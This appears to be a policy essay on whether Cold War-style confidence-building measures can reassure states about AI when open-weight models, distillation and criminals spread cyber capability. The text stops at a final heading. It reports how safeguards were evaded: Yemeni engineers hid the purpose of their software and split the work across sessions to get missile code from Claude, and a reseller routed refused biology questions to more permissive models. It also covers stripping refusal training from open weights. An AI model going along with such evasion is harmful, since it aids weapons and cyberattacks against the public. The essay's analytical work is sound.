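# State-to-state reassurance on AI when open weights and non-state actors spread the capability

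## How states reassure each other, and what the method assumes

Reassurance means giving a rival state evidence that one does not intend, and is not preparing, to harm it. Governments need it because of the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm in response, and two countries with no real quarrel can drift into an arms race or a war because neither could be sure of the other. Since states cannot see each other's intentions, hostile governments during the Cold War developed routines that made their conduct easier to observe and interpret.

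These routines are confidence-building measures: agreed steps, such as a declaration, a notification or a hotline, that lower fear and misreading. Unlike arms control, which caps or cuts arsenals, they work through transparency and cooperation, as Fujimoto and Benz explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A government that refuses to give up any tanks might still agree to announce their movements. The measures are also easy to enter and leave. According to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024), they have no legal force, need no vote in the US Congress, and lapse whenever a government wants to protest a rival's behavior. This helps explain their appeal for artificial intelligence. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue and an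 incident channel on AI.

### Three Cold War measures

The most exact example of this method is the notification rule in the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). Thirty-five members of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to notify one another in writing at least 42 days before any land exercise in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. The notice had to give the exercise's purpose, dates, area and forces. Above a set size, the host also had to invite observers, who could confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening in character". A state that doubted a neighbor's compliance could demand an inspection. The neighbor then had 24 hours to answer and 36 hours to let the inspectors in, and could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons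 for it, though no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

A data exchange covers forces that are standing still. The Vienna Document of 1990 came from a separate, later round of negotiations. According to the OSCE, the organization that succeeded the conference, it requires each member to send the others yearly information on its manpower, major weapons, deployment plans and military budget. Under a clause in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), other members may then visit units at their peacetime bases to evaluate this information.

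After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up an emergency hotline and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

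In each case, reassurance depends on the same sequence. One state discloses something that its rival can check with observers, inspectors, or its own satellites and ships. The rival then revises its estimate of what the first state intends and acts less fearfully, for example by not mobilizing its reserves. If the rival cannot check the disclosure, or has no reason to change its mind, the disclosure does not reassure it.

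### Why cheap promises change nothing

A government planning an attack will promise peace as readily as one that wants peace. Its rival therefore learns nothing from the promise, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let t be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the other state is benign. Suppose a benign state would make a certain gesture with probability b and a hostile one with probability h. After seeing the gesture, the rival should put the chance of a benign counterpart at

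t × b / (t × b + (1 − t) × h).

Suppose a rival starts with an estimate t of the probability that a state is benign, and that benign states make a certain gesture with probability b and hostile states with probability h. If b and h are equal, seeing the gesture leaves the estimate at t. The gesture raises the estimate only if hostile states make it less often than benign ones. For example, if t is one third, b is 0.9 and h is 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.6.

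How much trust a rival needs before it cooperates depends on what it stands to lose. In the standard model, a benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it cheats a cooperator, 0 if both refuse, and −1 if the other side cheats it. Let t be the probability the rival assigns to the other state being benign. If benign states cooperate and hostile ones cheat, the rival can expect 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, from cooperating and t from refusing, so cooperating is better only when t is above one half. In the example, the gesture raises t above one half, while a speech would have left it at one third.

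Theorists call such a gesture a costly signal, because a hostile state would lose more by making it than a benign one would. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that it succeeds only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The first gesture must also be large enough that a hostile state would not make it just to lull its victim before the stakes rise, but small enough that a benign state would still risk it.

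Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile" by fixing what that player could earn from cooperating or cheating. The players made an opening move, saw their partner's, guessed the partner's type and played a second round. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, so higher-stakes gestures did carry more information. The results gave less support to the model's more hopeful implication, that benign players can always reassure each other if they pick the right opening stakes. Where each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of the benign pairs still ended in conflict at middling stakes. Results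 from students playing for about a dollar may not carry over to foreign ministries, but Yoder and Haynes had designed an easy test for the model, so its failure at low trust deserves more attention than its success.

According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that readily repays cooperation gives hostile states a reason to act cooperatively too, so their good behavior reveals less about their intentions.

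By this reasoning, a Stockholm notice was more reassuring than a speech. A government that meant to attack under cover of an exercise had to either give six weeks' warning or skip the notice and alarm everyone. Giving notice was little trouble for a government that only wanted to train its troops.

### The 2023 list for AI

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the method to AI. It sets out six measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, hosted that year.

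| Measure | What it involves | Difficulty the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Lines between governments to clarify who, or what, caused an escalation | The other side may not answer: China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary in the balloon crisis of February 2023 |
| Incident sharing | A common record of model failures and misuse | No settled meaning of "incident", and unclear reasons to report one |
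| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents on a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to verify them, and adversaries may exaggerate or under-report |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Marks showing where a piece of content came from | Forgers can remove or fake the marks, and developers will apply them unevenly |
| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint probing of models for dangerous behavior, and rehearsed crises | Low trust makes even simulations hard to organize |
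| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common material for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests | Arms-export rules cover some of the information |

Most of these measures are disclosures, and the difficulty usually lies in checking them. Shoker and colleagues also point out in the proceedings that most developers of foundation models are not governments, so many of the measures will have to involve other parties. This has larger consequences than any item on the list. They add that officials may struggle to give assurances to another country if they do not know what capabilities exist inside their own. The workshop left out cyber risks on the ground that they deserved a separate forum. That was a reasonable way to keep the workshop manageable, but it excluded a field in which criminals and governments use much the same tools.

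### What the method takes for granted

When disclosure led states to behave more calmly, it did so under conditions that Cold War diplomats seldom had to spell out. One was that few actors mattered. Two governments shared the hotline, and although thirty-five signed at Stockholm, most of the troops that worried anyone belonged to two alliances. Private development brings in far more actors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a central repository for downloadable models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, though few of those were near the frontier, the most capable models of their time.

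The diplomats could also assume that governments controlled the dangerous activity. An armored division moves on its government's orders, so a promise about the division is a promise about the government's own conduct. Private companies drive AI development, so an official who offers assurances about a company's model is partly vouching for the company's conduct.

States also reassure each other through observation. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. No comparable instrument exists for finding out what harm an AI system might do. Knowing that a state has a model also reveals little, since the same model can summarize satellite data or help plan an attack. Observation works better for military hardware. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and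 Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a state that flies AI-guided drones along its border. The neighbors may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there, which the state can explain through ordinary notifications. This approach is harder to apply to a modified model on a rented server, because neighbors can't see where it is deployed.

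Finally, the method assumes that harm can be traced to whoever caused it. Uniforms identify soldiers, but nothing comparable identifies a criminal using a downloaded model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) notes that misuse is especially hard to trace when a model's weights are public. The criminal doesn't need much skill either, because underground markets sell ready-made AI attack tools, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

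The CSCE's Stockholm document covers danger from non-state actors, meaning people, firms and groups that are not organs of a government. One paragraph commits each state to take "all appropriate measures" to keep terrorists from using its territory. But the document's notices, observers and inspections all concern military activities, so it provides no means of checking the commitment on terrorism.

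### Hosted and open-weight models

How badly AI strains these assumptions depends a good deal on how developers release it. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to it. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Özcan and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open source" because developers often keep back the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. There are also arrangements between hosted and open-weight release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own needs) without receiving its weights.

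A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews these controls and finds that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safety mechanisms, build the model into an autonomous agent and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the publication of weights as the critical boundary. License terms do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the license forbade military use. Governments lose control too, because they can order a hosted model offline but cannot recall copies already in other countries.

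There are still good reasons to publish weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption and a spread of power beyond a small set of countries and laboratories as benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power, and says the best open-weight models are only several months behind the closed ones. Scrutiny also has some value for reassurance, since a rival can download an open-weight model and test what it can do, though testing won't reveal who else is running a copy or for what purpose.

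Governments can still make promises about their declared programs, meaning the activities they acknowledge and are willing to describe to one another. Suppose a government makes such promises honestly, admits inspectors to its military laboratories and keeps its word, while a criminal group abroad runs an altered copy of a model published by a company in that government's country. Do promises about national programs keep their value when much of the risk lies elsewhere?

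## How AI capability leaves national programs, and how fast

A promise about a national program is worth less if the dangerous capability soon appears outside it. How much less depends on how quickly the capability spreads from its first developer to other actors, a process called diffusion. Researchers usually measure the lag between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. Outsiders can also gain a capability without published weights if they copy a model's skills from its answers, buy access through a middleman, steal the model, or build an equally good one themselves.

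### Publishing the weights

Releasing a model with open weights gives the whole model to anyone who wants it. The developer's home government learns of the release from the company's announcement, but it does not see who takes a copy or what they do with it. It may not have examined the model beforehand. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but the framework reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

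Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, published the strongest open models of 2026, and the Chinese government has begun to treat some capabilities of such models as a security matter. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the proposal would cover a general-purpose model that can also do these things.

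A developer can try to remove a skill before publishing a model. Moonshot said it removed cyber-related data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed the model it replaced.

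### Copying skills through distillation

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on selected skills without transferring the stronger model itself. In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents that found the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

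The method requires the means to train a model, so its direct users are companies and universities rather than lone criminals. Criminals can benefit later if a company publishes the weights of the model it trained.

The home government depends on its companies to notice distillation because they hold the records of who asked what. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Companies can give such counts only after the answers have entered someone else's training data.

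On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which American models each had targeted. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies advised developers to improve detection, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Ordinary customers whom a developer wrongly suspected would also get these worse answers.

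The advisory said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it did not say that the government ordered them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed fit this description, since they encourage distillation in general without telling companies to distill American models. An honest Chinese account of state AI projects could therefore leave out all six campaigns.

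China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington had called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

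The Chinese defense has some merit. Distillation is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. The American complaint is mainly about the scale of the distillation and the way it is disguised.

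### Resold access and stolen weights

Some of that disguise comes from a gray market in access to hosted models. The advisory describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass customers' requests to an American model, getting around geographic restrictions and preventing tracing. Other intermediaries combine many customers' traffic and automatically hide information about each user, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anyone who can pay a reseller can use the model, though they never get its weights, and the developer and its government might not know who they are.

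Resold access is still easier to control than a downloaded copy, because the developer can close a suspicious account. But the operators described in the advisory switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one, so closing an account doesn't always help for long.

Stealing a model's weights would transfer as much capability as publishing them, but to a single holder with good reason to keep quiet. There is little public evidence on this kind of theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets, however, are not the same as a finished model. The lack of a well-documented case is weak reassurance, because a careful thief would leave the original in place and the home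 government might learn nothing until it saw the stolen capability in use.

### Building it independently

A second developer can also reach the same capability through its own work, without anything leaving the first developer. Z.ai trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). American export controls on Nvidia chips would not have prevented that training run.

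Not every advance needs a new base model, which is the product of the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, uses the same base as the company's June model, GLM-5.2. The company's description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains the model on particular kinds of task, and says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

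The American government cannot see how a Chinese company post-trains its models, and the Chinese government may not have been able to either. Z.ai itself did not foresee the result. If an official in Beijing had made an honest declaration in June of what Chinese companies' models could do, it would have been out of date by August.

The fall in training costs is harder to measure because published figures can omit large expenses. The American advisory argues that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model excludes the cost of the data the company acquired through distillation.

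### How far open models trail

The most detailed public measurement of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

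AISI calculated these figures by matching each open model with a closed model that had scored about the same, then counting the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web exploitation. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

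The other tests used simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

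The models differed more in price than in skill. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate frequent failures may get better value from a cheap model that is half a year behind.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, reached a similar result in its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall capability, a lag of six months. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The lag evidently depends on which skills the testers count, so a single figure for it may be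 misleading.

### Kimi K3 and the wider gap in writing exploits

In the same month, a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to show open models much further behind. AISI and CAISI tested the model after its launch on July 16 and published their results on July 23, a few days before the company was due to release the weights. CAISI (2026) describes two main tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and records how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

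| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model gained full control (of 41) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results as consistent with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag.

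The lag in months and the gap in scores are consistent because they measure different things. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026 with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. Four to seven months before Kimi K3's launch was between mid-December and mid-March, before either model was public. An open model could therefore keep to its usual schedule and still look far behind in July, because the frontier had advanced so much in the spring. AISI had warned that its own figure did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

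Task difficulty also contributed. Forty-three of AISI's 70 short tasks were at apprentice level or below, where older and newer models can get similar scores. ExploitBench concentrates on a hard skill in which the April models had taken a clear lead.

The evaluation was also preliminary. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user can't switch off the safeguards on a hosted model, so the practical advantage of attacking with a closed model is smaller than the table suggests.

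Later evidence doesn't show the lag closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their results don't prove that the gap has widened since July either. Meanwhile, closed models have improved again. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. That network has stronger defenses than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it.

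### How much distillation explains

American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their hosted models better, but only to the extent that Chinese models keep up by copying them through distillation. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the September advisory calls it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, as calling it only "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

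Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that this is because the model was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a model trained this way would learn a lot about programming but little about writing exploits. The explanation fits the scores, but a model that hadn't been trained for hacking would show the same pattern.

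The same argument weakens the official American view when applied to GLM-5.3. Z.ai says this model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. If hosted models refuse to demonstrate the skill, Z.ai probably didn't get most of it by copying demonstrations. Copying might still have helped indirectly. The advisory accuses the company of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, and better general coding could carry over into hacking. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the companies could do. On the public evidence, distillation has sped up Chinese developers by an unknown amount, and it would be risky to plan on the lag growing much if distillation stopped.

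### What it takes to use released weights

Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). If the weights are heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them takes at least 18 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 35 at one byte per parameter, and the model needs more memory while it runs. Designs that use only part of the model at a time, such as GLM-5 with about 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion, reduce the calculation for each word but still need access to all the weights.

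This rules out someone with only a laptop, but not anyone who can rent the machines, and smaller models need far fewer of them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's base model 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it 320 billion. By the same arithmetic, the compressed weights would fit on five chips at the higher figure and two at the lower. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on Firefox with about $1,000 of computing, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it did so without human help.

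Attackers' lack of skill is a more lasting limit, though models are weakening it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the Firefox case to argue that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. Tests on simulated networks also overstate what the models can do. "The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside the network, and nobody is defending it. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts therefore shows enough capability to attack a small, poorly protected company, but not a ministry or a bank. These tests also don't show what criminals have actually done with open models.

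Safeguards add very little once the weights are public and the developer has lost control over users. The main one left is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. AISI says that someone with the weights can often undo this training easily. That is often unnecessary, though. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks but complied when the testers tried again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but the result matches what the two government institutes found with other open models.

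### One capability from April to August 2026

Automated exploit development is one example of these routes and lags. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Delaying general release was meant to favor defenders, though withholding a model does not slow every kind of attacker equally.

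In June, the strongest open model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable as closed models from February. In July, Kimi K3 did better but gained full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench cases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing. A little under five months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use.

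Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is debatable. Fasano and colleagues describe both as strong at building exploits autonomously, and Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 crosses the same threshold. Barry's index places it lower, at the level of January or February, six to seven months before August and before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of thing less well, which is enough to matter to anyone running unpatched software.

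Suppose the United States had given China an accurate declaration of its AI capabilities every January, like the yearly exchange under the Vienna Document. The January 2026 declaration would have omitted Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet announced. The January 2027 declaration could correctly list it as a hosted model with restricted access, and a reader in Beijing might conclude that the capability was under control. GLM-5.3 would not appear, because it is not an American model. A matching Chinese declaration that covered only state programs would omit it too, because Z.ai is a private company.

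More frequent declarations would not fix this. A declaration dated July 1 would have shown Mythos Preview secure on Anthropic's servers, eight weeks before a model with a comparable skill became free to download. A wider declaration that also covered private companies' models would have come closer, but only if the government had known in time what Z.ai was about to discover in its own model.

The useful warning came from the company, which gave two weeks' notice, a third of the 42 days that the Stockholm rules required before a large military exercise. Outside testers did not always publish in time. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were due, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on September 17, nearly three weeks after that model's weights became available to download.

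## How much harm comes from actors outside governments

A downloadable model adds to the danger only if someone does harm with it. Outside governments, that someone could be a criminal, an armed group or terrorist, a firm whose system fails by accident, or a proxy that a government directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. The public record is detailed for criminals and much thinner for the others, and most of it concerns hosted models rather than downloadable ones.

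### Criminals

In one month of 2025, attackers using Anthropic's Claude targeted 17 organizations in health care, government and religion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes*. Some of their ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five larger operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each, either no government employer was proven or a private person did the work.

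| Actor | Reach | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data of about 200 organizations, taken through one software provider; access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Claude, partly on access keys stolen from victims |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which the actor sought $1.5 to $2.5 million; attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Claude, partly on stolen keys |
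| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 political and media targets; about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Claude, for a month on stolen keys |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Three missile programs and one failed rocket test | Claude, plus an offline simulation toolkit |
| Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | A surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards | Claude to build it, local models to run it |

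After robbing the 200 organizations, the ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported the same method in a campaign it suspected was state-sponsored, where the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Within a year, Anthropic was finding this method among every class of attacker it investigated.

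The figures in the table measure what attackers reached, and some of them might have got there without AI because they used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched software. Anthropic has no comparison group of similar criminals working without a model, and it chose its most notable cases. It also reports what the extortionist demanded but not what anyone paid, so the money lost is unknown.

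Wider statistics don't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an 87 percent yearly rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organizations, but judges that AI contributed little to such trends compared with other causes. Better detection may also explain part of the rise.

The losses that most worry officials have not happened. Banks warned the US Treasury that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems (Mueller 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). Fedwire, one of those systems, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. A long Fedwire outage would cause far greater losses than any case in the table.

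### Why open-weight misuse goes uncounted

All of Anthropic's cases involve a hosted model because Anthropic can only monitor its own servers. Attackers who download a capable open-weight model can use it "entirely offline and outside any oversight", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The intrusion may look the same to the victim whichever model the attacker used.

In three cases, Anthropic learned that someone was using another model only because they had also used Claude. The Malian platform runs on models installed on its own premises, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped his engineering work but not the surveillance. A China-based military researcher connected targeting software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. A reseller's engineers wrote code that automatically sent biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them.

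The size of the undercount is hard to judge. Criminals stole keys for Claude when they could have downloaded a model, which suggests that hosted models were still worth stealing access to while open ones lagged by several months. But a stolen key also makes its owner pay for the computing and makes the attack look like the owner's activity, so the thefts don't prove that the attackers needed a better model. The record also ends in August 2026, just as Z.ai was publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, so it doesn't include anything criminals have done with that model since then.

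### Armed groups and terrorists

The engineers in Yemen ran several copies of Claude as a software team. One wrote guidance code for missiles, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Their projects included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers got some past them by hiding the purpose of the software and splitting the work across sessions. Within hours of test-firing the rocket, they were asking Claude why the rocket had failed. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon.

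Anthropic does not name the engineers' employer. The Houthi movement, which Iran arms, governs much of northern Yemen. If the engineers worked for the Houthis, their project could count as the work of an armed group, a government or a proxy.

Terrorists have so far gained less. Attackers used AI in planning several attacks in 2025, including the New Orleans truck attack and the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) found little evidence that AI made the attacks much worse than older methods would have. It also cites Europol's figures for 2024, which list 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. Terrorists used generative AI for propaganda.

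To think about catastrophic attacks, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard risk formula:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity.

AI advice could raise the first two factors. A model can answer questions, which a bomb-making manual can't, and a plotter can use it without confiding in a human mentor who might be an informant. Severity is harder to raise, because attackers still have to obtain materials, build a device and deliver it without detection. Bomb-making instructions have circulated freely for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks. The three researchers therefore think AI planning help is unlikely to increase severity in the near term, though they consider an increase a realistic possibility once AI agents can handle more of the practical work.

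Practical skill also spreads through war. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion later for drone training, although attacks were already increasing by then. Kempkey and colleagues stress that such routes have so far spread human skill, not AI.

### Accidents and proxies

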